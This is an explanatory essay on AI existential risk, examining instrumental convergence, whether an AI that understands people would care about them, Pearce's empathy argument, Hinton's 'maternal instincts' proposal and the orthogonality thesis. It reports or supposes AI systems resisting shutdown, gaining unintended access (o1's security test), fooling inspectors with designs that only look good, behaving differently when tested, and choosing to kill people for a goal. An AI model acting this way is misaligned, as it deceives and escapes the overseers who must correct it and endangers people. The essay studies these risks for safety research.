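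Thorstad ran a simple test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, using a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and it proposed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and said its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

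The answer suggests that a language model need not interpret an instruction as literally as Russell's machine does. But Thorstad reports only one conversation, which cannot show how often GPT-4o would answer this way, and his question about infecting everyone made the right answer obvious. GPT-4o also only had to describe what it would do. It had no laboratory and nothing to gain by taking more power.

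In an older experiment that Thorstad discusses, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) observed the behaviour of a simple agent trained in a game in which it used keys to open chests. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. The keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent had come to pursue them for their own sake. This suggests that an AI could learn to seek resources directly from training, without reasoning that they would help it achieve something else. Thorstad replies that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make this kind of mistake, and GPT-4o's answer to him was that hoarding keys would be a poor strategy.

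The behaviour of OpenAI's o1 in its security test is closer to what Omohundro described, because the model gained access that nobody had meant it to have. However, its task was to break into a computer, so getting access was most of the job. An agent that did the same while booking a flight would be much better evidence for instrumental convergence. Even then, if its instructions implied that finishing the task came before everything else, the agent might resist shutdown out of obedience, without having worked out that staying on was useful.

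## How much must an AI understand about people to be able to kill them?

An incentive to resist shutdown or gather resources is harmless in an AI that cannot act on it. In a 2013 essay, the writer Rob Bensinger rejected a familiar argument for not worrying about AI, which he framed as a dilemma. The argument is that an AI told to be friendly either doesn't understand the instruction, in which case it is too dumb to harm anyone, or does understand it, in which case getting it to obey should be easy.

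Yudkowsky imagined an AI, trained to recognise smiling faces, that fills the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2006 objection that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argues in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that understanding ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that an AI which understood human morality could probably be made to follow it.

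### Killing without understanding

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century without understanding anything about them. But the idea that something must understand people to defeat them is partly right, as the end of smallpox shows. Health workers traced each outbreak and vaccinated everyone near it. The virus could not anticipate them, and by 1980 it was extinct outside laboratories.

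A machine that did have a model of people, but a poor one, killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber was testing a Volvo that it had fitted with its own self-driving software. The car was doing about 44 miles per hour when the woman, who was 49, walked across the road pushing a bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The official investigators came from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline of how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

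| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
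| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the car hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider jaywalkers. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been and predicted her path from the new label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. None of these predictions fitted a person walking steadily across the road.

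The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm. By then the car could no longer avoid the woman within the braking limit Uber had set, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Her death had other causes too. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the distraction of the safety driver, who had her phone with her and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's lax oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had set Volvo's emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in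 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber designed its software to avoid people, but the software did not account for how they behave, and this made it more dangerous. But the car could not prevent anyone from correcting it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object.

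### Opponents who fight back

An AI that had to overcome alert and organised people would face a harder task. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an argument for extinction must explain both how the harm begins and why human intervention and adaptation would fail. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and a disaster that surprised some of them would warn others.

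In principle, a machine could defeat a person without modelling him at all. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary time machine, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A man tries to use it to get his mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He reaches for a button that registers regret, but the device also selects against futures in which he presses it, so a burning beam falls on him before he can reach it.

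The Outcome Pump doesn't need to understand psychology because it can discard any future in which the man succeeds. A real machine has to predict the results of its actions, including what people will do if they can interfere. It might reduce this work by preparing for the worst, as a chess engine does when it plans for its opponent's best reply. But the rules of chess determine every legal move, while nobody has a list of everything that eight billion people could do to a data centre. Even to plan for the worst, the AI would need to know that people can cut power lines, set traps and pretend to cooperate. It would need to know far more if it depended on engineers to keep it running while it prepared to attack them.

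An AI doesn't need sympathy or empathy to predict people in this way, but it would probably come to understand some of what they want. Davis argues that an AI that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people, so a master manipulator would need a good grasp of what they consider moral.

The first half of the dilemma is therefore roughly right about an AI that has to defeat organised resistance by itself. If it understood nothing about people, it would probably lose, unless it was so fast or so well placed that they had no time to respond. The first half is wrong about accidents and about AI that people use as a weapon, since those people can supply whatever understanding the AI lacks. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy.

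### Why knowing a wish does not make it a goal

If an AI capable of defeating humanity would know what people want, perhaps developers could simply tell it to respect those wishes. Davis proposes choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences. The AI would read their biographies and follow an instruction not to do anything that they "would have mostly seriously disapproved of". He offers this as a minimum standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving people, not as a complete ethics.

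MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) replies that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. Natural selection produced people by favouring genes that left more copies of themselves. Biology students understand this and still use contraception, because they want other things, such as sex and companionship, which used to result in more children than they do now.

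In the earlier formula, U = G + w × H, learning what people want improves an AI's estimate of how well they fare (H) but does not change the weight it gives their welfare (w). An indifferent AI would use the knowledge only for its other aims, for example to work out which lies people will believe. Hibbard's objection to the smiling faces has the same problem. The AI could know that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, but if the network that scores outcomes counts both as smiles, the AI has no reason to act on the difference.

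Loosemore considers an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Its programmers protest that this must be an error, but the AI treats its conclusion as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Yet a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its design may contain mistakes and that its reasoning sometimes fails. He thinks that a mind with this contradiction at its centre could not outwit humanity, and would probably redesign itself to remove the contradiction. He objected when people took him to be saying simply that an AI too dumb to understand is too dumb to harm.

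*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, argues that the AI would not be mistaken about any fact. It would listen to its programmers' protests and correctly conclude that they now regard its goal as an error, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they want. This seems right, because the protests are excellent evidence of what the programmers meant but give the AI a reason to stop only if its goal depends on what they meant.

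Programmers could try to build in that dependence by requiring the AI to check with them. Yudkowsky objected that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore found this odd, because an AI required to consult them before acting would have to ask before it rewired anybody. But they are discussing different instructions. Only the AI that maximises satisfaction has a reason to tamper with its programmers, since Loosemore's treats their prior consent as a condition of every action. Loosemore is right that requiring consent would be safer, but developers would still have to make the AI care about consent.

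Loosemore also argues that these dangers are specific to AI that reasons from explicit logical statements towards a single goal. He prefers networks in which many weak constraints together produce both thought and motivation, so that no single badly worded goal can determine what the AI does. Today's neural networks resemble his design more than the one he criticized. However, his examples of such networks working are the world's seven billion people, and people have often killed others while understanding that their victims wanted to live.

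Davis asks where the technical difficulty lies. According to Bensinger's 2013 essay, it lies in the order of events, because programmers have to give an AI its goal before it becomes a superintelligence and so cannot use its later intelligence to decide what that goal should be. Once the AI is intelligent enough to see their mistake, it may not be motivated to correct it. MIRI adds that developers can more easily see whether an AI is getting better at vision than whether it is getting better at ethics, and that ethical failures need not make it any less powerful.

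The argument about timing was stronger when people expected to write an AI's goals by hand. A language model learns roughly what "be friendly" means while it is still weak enough to retrain, and developers can reward it for acting on that meaning. Natural selection could not reward our ancestors for acting on a concept of genes, because they had no such concept. The contraception example shows that a mind can know what its training favoured without wanting it, but not that training an AI is likely to produce this result. Researchers need experiments to find out how often today's models act on the wishes they understand. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky insisted that his point was about what it takes to make a superintelligence value the right things, and that he had never doubted it could predict them.

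*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers a more modest defence of the hopeful view. It argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions safely, not one whose long-term aims they would be glad to see pursued without limit, and that this goal can tolerate more error in the AI's motives. The range of acceptable motives is therefore wider than Bensinger supposed when he called friendliness all-or-nothing. But the AI must still be motivated to follow instructions safely as well as able to understand them, so even this defence concedes that understanding is not enough.

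### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

If an AI needs to predict people in order to defeat them, its developers might try to stop it from learning how. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) called for more practical work on safe AI that does not use models of human preferences or behaviour. Most safety research at the time tried instead to teach AI what people value.

The most obvious benefit of an AI's ignorance about people would be protection against manipulation. An AI with a good psychological model of its overseers can work out what they will overlook and how they will react, and a small error in its design might lead it to use that model against them. Ignorance would also limit the damage from some bugs. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, an AI built to satisfy human preferences would try to frustrate them. This is the malicious case,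 in which w is negative, and it could be worse than extinction. With the same bug, an AI built to solve puzzles would merely avoid solving them. *Thoughts on Human Models* also raises the worry that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI understands the people checking it. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and people check the design before building it. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about these people, a design that looks good to them probably is good. But if it also knows what impresses them, the design may be a bad one that looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

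As a made-up example, suppose that 20 of every 100 designs are good, and that inspectors approve all the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. They approve 28 designs, 71% of which are good. If the AI has learned what inspectors look for and gets nine tenths of its bad designs past them, they approve 92, only 22% of which are good. Keeping the AI ignorant of what inspectors look for would not eliminate the problem, because engineers who keep adjusting a system until its designs look right may accidentally select one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker.

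Keeping an AI ignorant of people would have serious drawbacks. If it could prove theorems or build machines atom by atom but knew nothing about people, its owners would have to work out how to use those abilities to improve the world. They would also have to describe each task completely, whereas an AI that understood people could fill in some of the gaps. Understanding people might also make an AI better at many jobs, so a company whose AI lacked that understanding could lose business to one whose AI had it. Human supervision would be harder too, because every correction teaches the AI something about the person making it.

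It may not be possible to keep an AI completely ignorant of people. The task of running a transport system contains information about people because the system carries passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Developers of the leading language models have trained them on human text, and the models have learned a great deal about people.

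An AI's ignorance of people also protects them only from harms that depend on knowing about them. In the earlier example of 100 units of energy, an AI that had never heard of people would use the 10 units they need to stay alive just as readily as one that knew about them but did not care. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all. Uber's software fell between the two. It had categories for pedestrians and bicycles but did not account for a woman pushing her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

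A capable AI might not stay ignorant about people for long. If something kept cutting off its power, an AI that was good at prediction would have a practical reason to study the cause, and would begin to learn about people from their attempts to stop it.

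## Would an AI that understood human suffering be moved by it?

To outwit people, an AI would need to predict them and would probably learn much of what they want, but it could use this knowledge without caring about them. The philosopher David Pearce argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that such indifference is possible only if the AI's understanding is incomplete. He thinks a mind that fully understood suffering would feel it, and would therefore want it to stop.

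### Pearce's argument

Pearce accepts that kindness and intelligence look unrelated. There is nothing obviously contradictory about an evil God, and some sociopaths do well on IQ tests. These sociopaths know that their victims suffer but don't care. Pearce thinks their knowledge is incomplete, though. Someone who had never felt pain could learn which nerves fire when a hand touches a hot stove, how fast the hand pulls back and what its owner will shout. She still wouldn't know what the burn feels like, which Pearce considers a fact about the world.

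He does not number the steps of his argument, but it amounts to this:

1. A complete intelligence represents what experiences are like, as well as their structure and effects.
2. To represent a pain completely is to feel it as if it were one's own.
3. Anyone who feels a pain as their own is moved to stop it.
4. A complete intelligence, which Pearce calls a "full-spectrum superintelligence", therefore could not wantonly hurt anyone.

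Pearce's model for such a mind is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone touch another person. He says that someone with the condition who sees you cut yourself may feel pain as sharp as yours, and may share your pleasure just as strongly. He thinks this makes deliberate cruelty almost impossible, and suggests that people might one day engineer a more general version of it into themselves. He admits that people with the condition today can still act badly because they reason no better than anyone else, a limitation that a full-spectrum superintelligence would not have.

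Pearce also thinks ordinary people share the sociopath's defect to a lesser degree. Each of us seems to ourselves to be at the centre of the world, an illusion that evolution favoured because it helped our ancestors reproduce. If he is right, not caring about a stranger's pain is a mistake about reality, and greater intelligence should correct it as it corrects other mistakes.

The answer depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Pearce lists six requirements for full-spectrum intelligence: uniting separate sensations into a single experience of the world, having a self, reading other minds, telling what matters, reasoning in different states of consciousness (such as dreams), and having the skills that IQ tests measure. He says faster computers will clearly speed up only the last. An AI that can tell what matters is already close to being good, so this requirement builds part of the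 conclusion into the definition. Pearce calls the question of what matters "hugely contentious".

Pearce also doubts that a digital computer could meet the requirements. He suspects that the brain uses quantum effects to unite colours, shapes and movements into one experience, and ordinary computers do not use quantum effects in this way. He acknowledges that few researchers agree, and cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that heat would destroy such effects in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Pearce expects the first full-spectrum superintelligences to be our own genetically enhanced descendants. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that the digital AI companies are building would be safe, and he concedes that an unfeeling machine could still convert the world's matter into something else. Someone who thinks that computers can be conscious might still hope to extend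 the argument to them.

### A machine that knows it is hurting people

In 2013 Pearce defended his view against Yudkowsky and others in the comments on an introduction to decision theory on LessWrong, a web forum. Yudkowsky's counterexample was an AI that maximises paperclips. It predicts what each action would lead to and chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. It feels no pleasure or pain. It would know that it was making people miserable and violating their strongest preferences, but it would not care unless this affected the number of paperclips.

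Yudkowsky mainly disputed the claim that representing a pain completely means feeling it. He argued that an AI could predict everything a person in pain would do, say and write without itself having anything like pain. He also challenged Pearce to explain how knowledge of pain would change what the AI did. For Pearce to be right, knowing some fact would have to determine a mind's actions, however its designers had built it.

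Pearce granted that an unconscious machine of this kind could exist, but denied that it would understand what it was doing. He said that anyone who is not disturbed by torture has not understood it. If the machine ever discovered consciousness, he thought it would have learned something momentous about nature, and he could not see how its goals would survive.

Another participant parodied this argument by saying that anyone who does not want to maximise paperclips has not understood their appeal. Pearce argued that the two cases differ because pain feels bad in itself, and there is no evidence of any feeling that makes paperclips good in the same way. This is a fair answer to the parody, but it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's machine, which can make paperclips without feeling anything about them.

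Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's view is tempting. He proposed that the brain's representation of happiness contains an instruction to pursue it, but people can't detect this instruction by introspection and notice only a feeling that seems worth having. Because they use a human brain to imagine another mind understanding happiness, they imagine that mind feeling the same pull. An AI could instead take the representation apart and work out what each piece does. This account is speculative and did not persuade Pearce, but the paperclip maximiser counterexample doesn't depend on it.

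Yudkowsky granted that Pearce could define "knowledge" so that nobody knows what pain is without feeling it. But an AI would not gain this kind of knowledge merely by getting better at predicting and manipulating the world. It also seems that lacking it would not stop a paperclip maximiser from killing people, whether or not we call the maximiser ignorant.

### Feeling a pain and acting on it

Rob Bensinger (RobbBB in the discussion) thought Pearce's view deserved more careful consideration, and separated two questions about it. One is whether a feeling can occur without motivating whoever has it. The philosopher David Lewis imagined "mad pain", which feels like ordinary pain but has none of its usual effects. If mad pain is possible, someone could feel another person's pain and have no urge to stop it, so step 3 of Pearce's argument fails. Some philosophers would reply that a state that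 carries no urge to stop it would not be pain.

Bensinger also asked whether a mind must undergo a feeling to know all the facts about it. If not, step 2 fails, even if every pain motivates whoever feels it. He suggested that a mind might accurately represent one kind of experience using another, much as a thermal camera shows heat as colour. Pearce's argument works only if pain always motivates whoever feels it and knowing all the facts about pain requires feeling it.

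Some of Pearce's own evidence makes the first of these harder to defend. He pointed out that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting something and enjoying it. Drugs that act on the opioid system can cause bliss without desire, and boosting dopamine while disabling opioid pathways can cause desire without pleasure. He used this against Yudkowsky's claim that the appeal of happiness is just the brain's record of its own motivation. Yudkowsky answered that the memory of a drug's bliss makes people want it again, though he said he was near the limits of what he could be confident about. But if people can feel bliss without being moved to seek it, Pearce needs a further reason to think that nobody could feel pain without being moved to stop it.

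To predict a person accurately, an AI might run a simulation so detailed that the simulated person really suffered. Several participants argued that this suffering would not change what the AI did unless the simulation was connected to the part of the AI that chose its actions. One compared it to painting "suffering is wrong" on a stone, which would not make the stone swerve when thrown at someone's head. Another said that a sensible designer of a paperclip maximiser would deliberately keep its model of people separate from its goal.

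Pearce answered that a mind which represented someone else's point of view as literally its own could not wantonly harm that person, because doing so would be like harming itself. This is a coherent account of a benevolent mind, but it excludes sealed-off pain by defining full understanding so that such pain doesn't count. It also gives no reason to think a powerful AI would have full understanding in that sense.

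### Would an AI model people on itself?

People often understand others by drawing on their own experience. Someone who sees a friend trap a finger in a door remembers what that is like and winces. An excerpt from Pearce's essay appeared online as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* Gordon Worley objected in 2019 that its argument takes this feature of human minds for granted. People model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and he saw no reason to expect empathy from a mind that doesn't. The site's author replied that an AI which could not understand every subjective point of view would not count as full-spectrum. This defends the definition but leaves open what real AI systems would be like.

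Using oneself as a model for how others feel works well between people because they have similar bodies and brains. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) found that simulated agents could use this method too. Each agent tried to keep its internal state healthy and displayed outward signs of that state. The agents learned to infer a partner's state by finding, in effect, the state that would have made them display the same signs themselves. This required both agents to express their states in similar ways. An AI without a humanlike body would often be wrong if it assumed that people worked as it did. It can instead learn about people from the billions of pages they have written.

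A network might reuse its model of itself to represent others simply because doing so saves space. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small neural networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad and looked for something like mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Similar patterns appeared when the networks were an appropriate size and the game tied the two characters' fates together. Wyrick attributes this to limited capacity, which forces a network to reuse what it has learned, whereas a very large network can memorise each situation separately.

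If that is right, there is less reason to expect empathy to emerge by itself in a superintelligence, which would have plenty of capacity. But reusing patterns may also be efficient in large networks, and a toy game cannot show what they would do. Even if a network uses the same artificial neurons for its own distress and for another's, this does not prove that it feels anything or that it will help. Wyrick reports that the patterns supported self-preservation as well as cooperation.

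### Psychopathy

Pearce discussed the obvious human counterexample, psychopathic people, in the 2013 debate. He accepted that they may predict people's behaviour better than those people can themselves. But he said they still have the illusion that they are the centre of the world, so they do not understand their victims' pain as they understand their own. The two meta-analyses mentioned earlier partly support him, because they suggest that psychopathic people lack some understanding of others as well as care for them.

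A brain-imaging experiment is harder to reconcile with his view. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Harma Meffert and colleagues compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 other people. The participants watched videos of emotional interactions between people's hands and experienced similar interactions themselves. When they simply watched, the brain regions involved in such experiences were less active in the offenders than in the others. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel with the people in the videos, the difference shrank markedly.

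The offenders apparently could share other people's feelings to some extent but did not usually do so. An AI could similarly represent pain from the inside only when that was useful for a prediction. The study was small, and activity in the same brain region does not prove that the feeling is the same, but the results suggest that being able to feel with someone is different from being disposed to.

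In *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024), William Stewart uses psychopathy to argue that machines will never be trustworthy. He agrees with Pearce that one must feel pain to understand it, but thinks this requires a central nervous system, which nobody can manufacture or simulate. In his view, an AI's sympathy would therefore be an imitation, like a psychopath's. Any loving behavior would be a strategy it could abandon "in a single processing cycle" once another strategy looked better.

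Stewart is right about an AI whose kindness is only a means to something else, but he assumes that a machine without feelings could be kind only in that way. If an AI valued human welfare as a final goal, changing strategy would give it no reason to stop caring, because its strategies would serve that goal. Having a nervous system also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Pearce notes that men killed more than 100 million other people in the twentieth century, and nearly all of those killers could feel pain.

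### Why shared pain may not lead to help

Experiments by Yoshida and Man give some support to Pearce's claim that feeling another's distress leads to helping. They compared agents that could observe a partner's internal state with agents whose own state got worse when their partner's did. In all three of the simple environments tested, the agents helped one another only when their states were linked in this way.

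However, the agents came to care because the researchers had created the link, not because they were intelligent or well informed. The link gave each agent a reason to improve its own state. In a simple environment, the way to do that may be to help its partner, but an AI in the real world would have more ways to improve its own state.

Suppose that an AI scores one point for each paperclip it makes and loses a point for each unit of human pain that it feels. It can make 100 paperclips, and the people around it are causing it 20 units of pain. These made-up figures show what it could do about that:

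| Action | Paperclips given up | Pain felt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Help the people until they feel no pain | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Kill them instantly and painlessly | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Switch off the sensors that detect their pain | 1 | 0 | 99 |

An AI that is distressed by human pain, and wants only to end its own distress, does best by switching off its sensors or, if its developers prevent that, by killing everyone. It would see something wrong with these solutions only if it cared about how people fared, and not just about how their pain made it feel. In the earlier formula, relief from its own distress would be part of G, the things it pursues apart from human welfare, and w could still be zero.

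Wyrick notes in a review of research on empathy that someone overwhelmed by another person's pain may try to reduce their own discomfort instead of helping. People do this when they cross the road to avoid a beggar. Sharing feelings can also lead people to favour their own group. Pearce raises a similar problem with oxytocin, a bonding hormone he considers as a way of making people kinder. By strengthening bonds within a group, it can make people more hostile to outsiders.

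*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews attempts to give robots something like feelings. A low battery could stand in for hunger, and an overheating motor for being too hot. Lim had earlier proposed sending such signals through an artificial version of the insula, a brain region that monitors the state of the body and is also active when people feel pain or empathise with others. Human caregivers taught a basic version of this robot through praise, prohibition and comfort, roughly as parents teach an infant.

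Lim and Yalçin ask whether anyone should build a robot that really felt sorry for people. Such a robot might need to be able to feel pain, so building it could mean inflicting pain on it. A robot in pain would also want to reduce that pain, which amounts to a survival instinct, and unlike the chess-playing robot, it might protect itself for its own sake. It might try to eliminate whatever was hurting it, including people who had come to it for sympathy. This warning is hypothetical, but it means that trying to make AI empathetic could add a motive to harm people that an unfeeling AI would not have.

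Sincere compassion can also be lethal. Pearce thinks that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, because some people might conclude that ending all life is the only way to end suffering, and act on it. He also doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would let "omnivorous killer apes" like us walk the Earth in our present form, and suggests that it might turn the matter in a person's body into "a blissful smart angel". Even if every step of his argument is correct, it rules out only wanton harm by a full-spectrum superintelligence, which could still replace people.

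### Hinton's maternal instincts

If understanding does not bring care, developers would have to build care in. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his reasoning. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. He thinks trying to dominate such a system would fail, and that the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts". He expects an AI that does not parent people to replace them.

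Futurism's *Mommy Issues* derided the proposal, calling the theory strange and summing it up as turning AI agents into mothers for "their idiot babies". The comparison has weaknesses. A baby's cries can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what happens next, so people in the baby's position would have given up control over most of their lives. Mothers also care most about their own children and may harm others to protect them. And babies did not design their mothers' instincts. Natural selection produced maternal care over millions of years, and developers would have to find another method. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton said he did not know how to do it technically.

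Hinton wants an AI that gives people's survival a large positive weight for its own sake. A mother and her baby are an example of such care lasting despite a huge difference in ability, but the proposal does not depend on the details of motherhood.

Hinton does not think today's systems care about people in this way. In September 2026, he said their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not human well-being (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). A month later, at a science festival in the Canary Islands, he argued that AI is already conscious. He treats being conscious as nearly the same as being aware, according to Fabbretti's *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (2026). Part of his evidence is that some models appear to notice when researchers are testing them and then behave differently.

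Many researchers reject this. Fabbretti notes that a model could have learned to behave differently in tests without having any inner experience. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, calls AI consciousness an illusion and thinks fears of extinction are exaggerated. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, says current systems do not feel or suffer.

Hinton believes that AI systems understand what they say and have experiences comparable to ours, but he does not expect them to care about people unless developers make them. If they don't, he said, "we're toast". Pearce could answer that such systems would still lack full-spectrum understanding, because a system can be conscious without feeling other people's pain. The two would then agree that consciousness alone does not make an AI safe.

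EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that Hinton also questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would last once it could change its own code. In 2025 he had been fairly hopeful, saying that most AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct because they would not want people to die. Omohundro applied the same reasoning to the chess robot.

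The argument that an AI would preserve its sensitivity to human suffering works only if the AI cares about people's welfare. An AI that helped people merely because their suffering distressed it would instead have an incentive to delete that sensitivity, since this would be the easiest way to feel better.

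## Would a highly intelligent AI work out that killing people is wrong, and act on it?

Pearce expected a superintelligence to become kind by feeling people's pain, but an AI might instead become kind by reasoning. A person who has never gone hungry can conclude that it is wrong to let strangers starve, and a superintelligence would reason far better than that person.

The philosophical argument that a highly intelligent AI would work out that killing people is wrong, and act on it, has three premises. The first is that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them (*moral realism*), and that killing people is wrong. The second is that a superintelligence would discover that killing people is wrong, as it would discover other facts. The third is that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong necessarily has some motive not to do it (*motivational internalism*).

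The argument needs all three premises. If there are no moral facts, or nobody can know them, the AI cannot discover that killing people is wrong. If it could know this without being motivated by it, the knowledge might not affect what it does. The argument depends most on internalism, the premise that moral beliefs motivate, because the other two premises give the AI only a belief.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), credits this argument to Olle Häggström and cites a 2020 survey of philosophers to show that its premises are respectable. Among specialists in metaethics, which studies the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% opposed it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the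 true figure is probably lower.

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a superintelligence would do what is right. Dung accepts in a footnote that this might include causing human extinction, if extinction were morally good, and adds that people probably ought not to resist in that case.

### Strong desires and future Tuesdays

Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis starts from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone, without a desire, cannot move anyone to act. A man who believes that his kitchen is on fire runs outside because he also wants to avoid being burned. If Hume was right, an AI could believe that killing is wrong and still kill people.

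Bostrom argues that even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an AI could have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Overriding desires are a serious problem for the internalist argument, because under internalism a moral belief guarantees only *some* motive. In the earlier example, the AI gained 10 points by using the energy that people needed to live. If its belief that killing is wrong gave it an opposing motive worth 3 points, it would still gain 7 points overall by killing them. Many people likewise judge that eating meat is wrong but eat it anyway.

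Bostrom also argues that someone can be intelligent without being fully rational, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but Bostrom says the man could still be highly intelligent, since he could be a superb planner.

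A moral realist can reasonably reply that a man who disregards pain on certain days of the week only has to think clearly to see that the day makes no difference to how much something hurts. A mind vastly more intelligent than any human would presumably likewise see that paperclips are not worth making and that suffering matters. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but it also gave them a general ability to reason, which they use for mathematics and ethics. It would be odd if an AI mastered every other subject but not ethics. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser does not prove much. We can also imagine a brilliant biologist who denies evolution, but we would expect anyone that good at reasoning to accept it eventually.

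This makes it more plausible that a superintelligence would discover moral facts, if there are any, but it gives less support to the claim that those facts would motivate it. Parfit's man already cares about pain on the other six days, and on Tuesdays once they arrive, so an argument about consistency can appeal to that concern. An AI that has only ever wanted paperclips has no such concern. The biologist is also making a factual mistake, which will lead to bad predictions about, for example, how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

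A paperclip maximiser could kill people without being mistaken about anything. It could even agree that paperclips are worthless and still make them. Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis* (2025) that the value of human life does not enter its calculation, so when it takes someone apart for raw material, it is not disagreeing with anybody about that value.

### What somebody could build

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong leaves metaethics aside and asks which minds could exist. He concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because an AI that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any mind that had it. Excluding such cases, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal.

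His first example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal someone gives it. No real computer could run AIXI, but suppose such an agent used its unlimited resources to try to design a practical AI that shared its goal. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis for some goal has to say that an agent with that goal would fail, and that a human society would also fail if it spent a million years trying.

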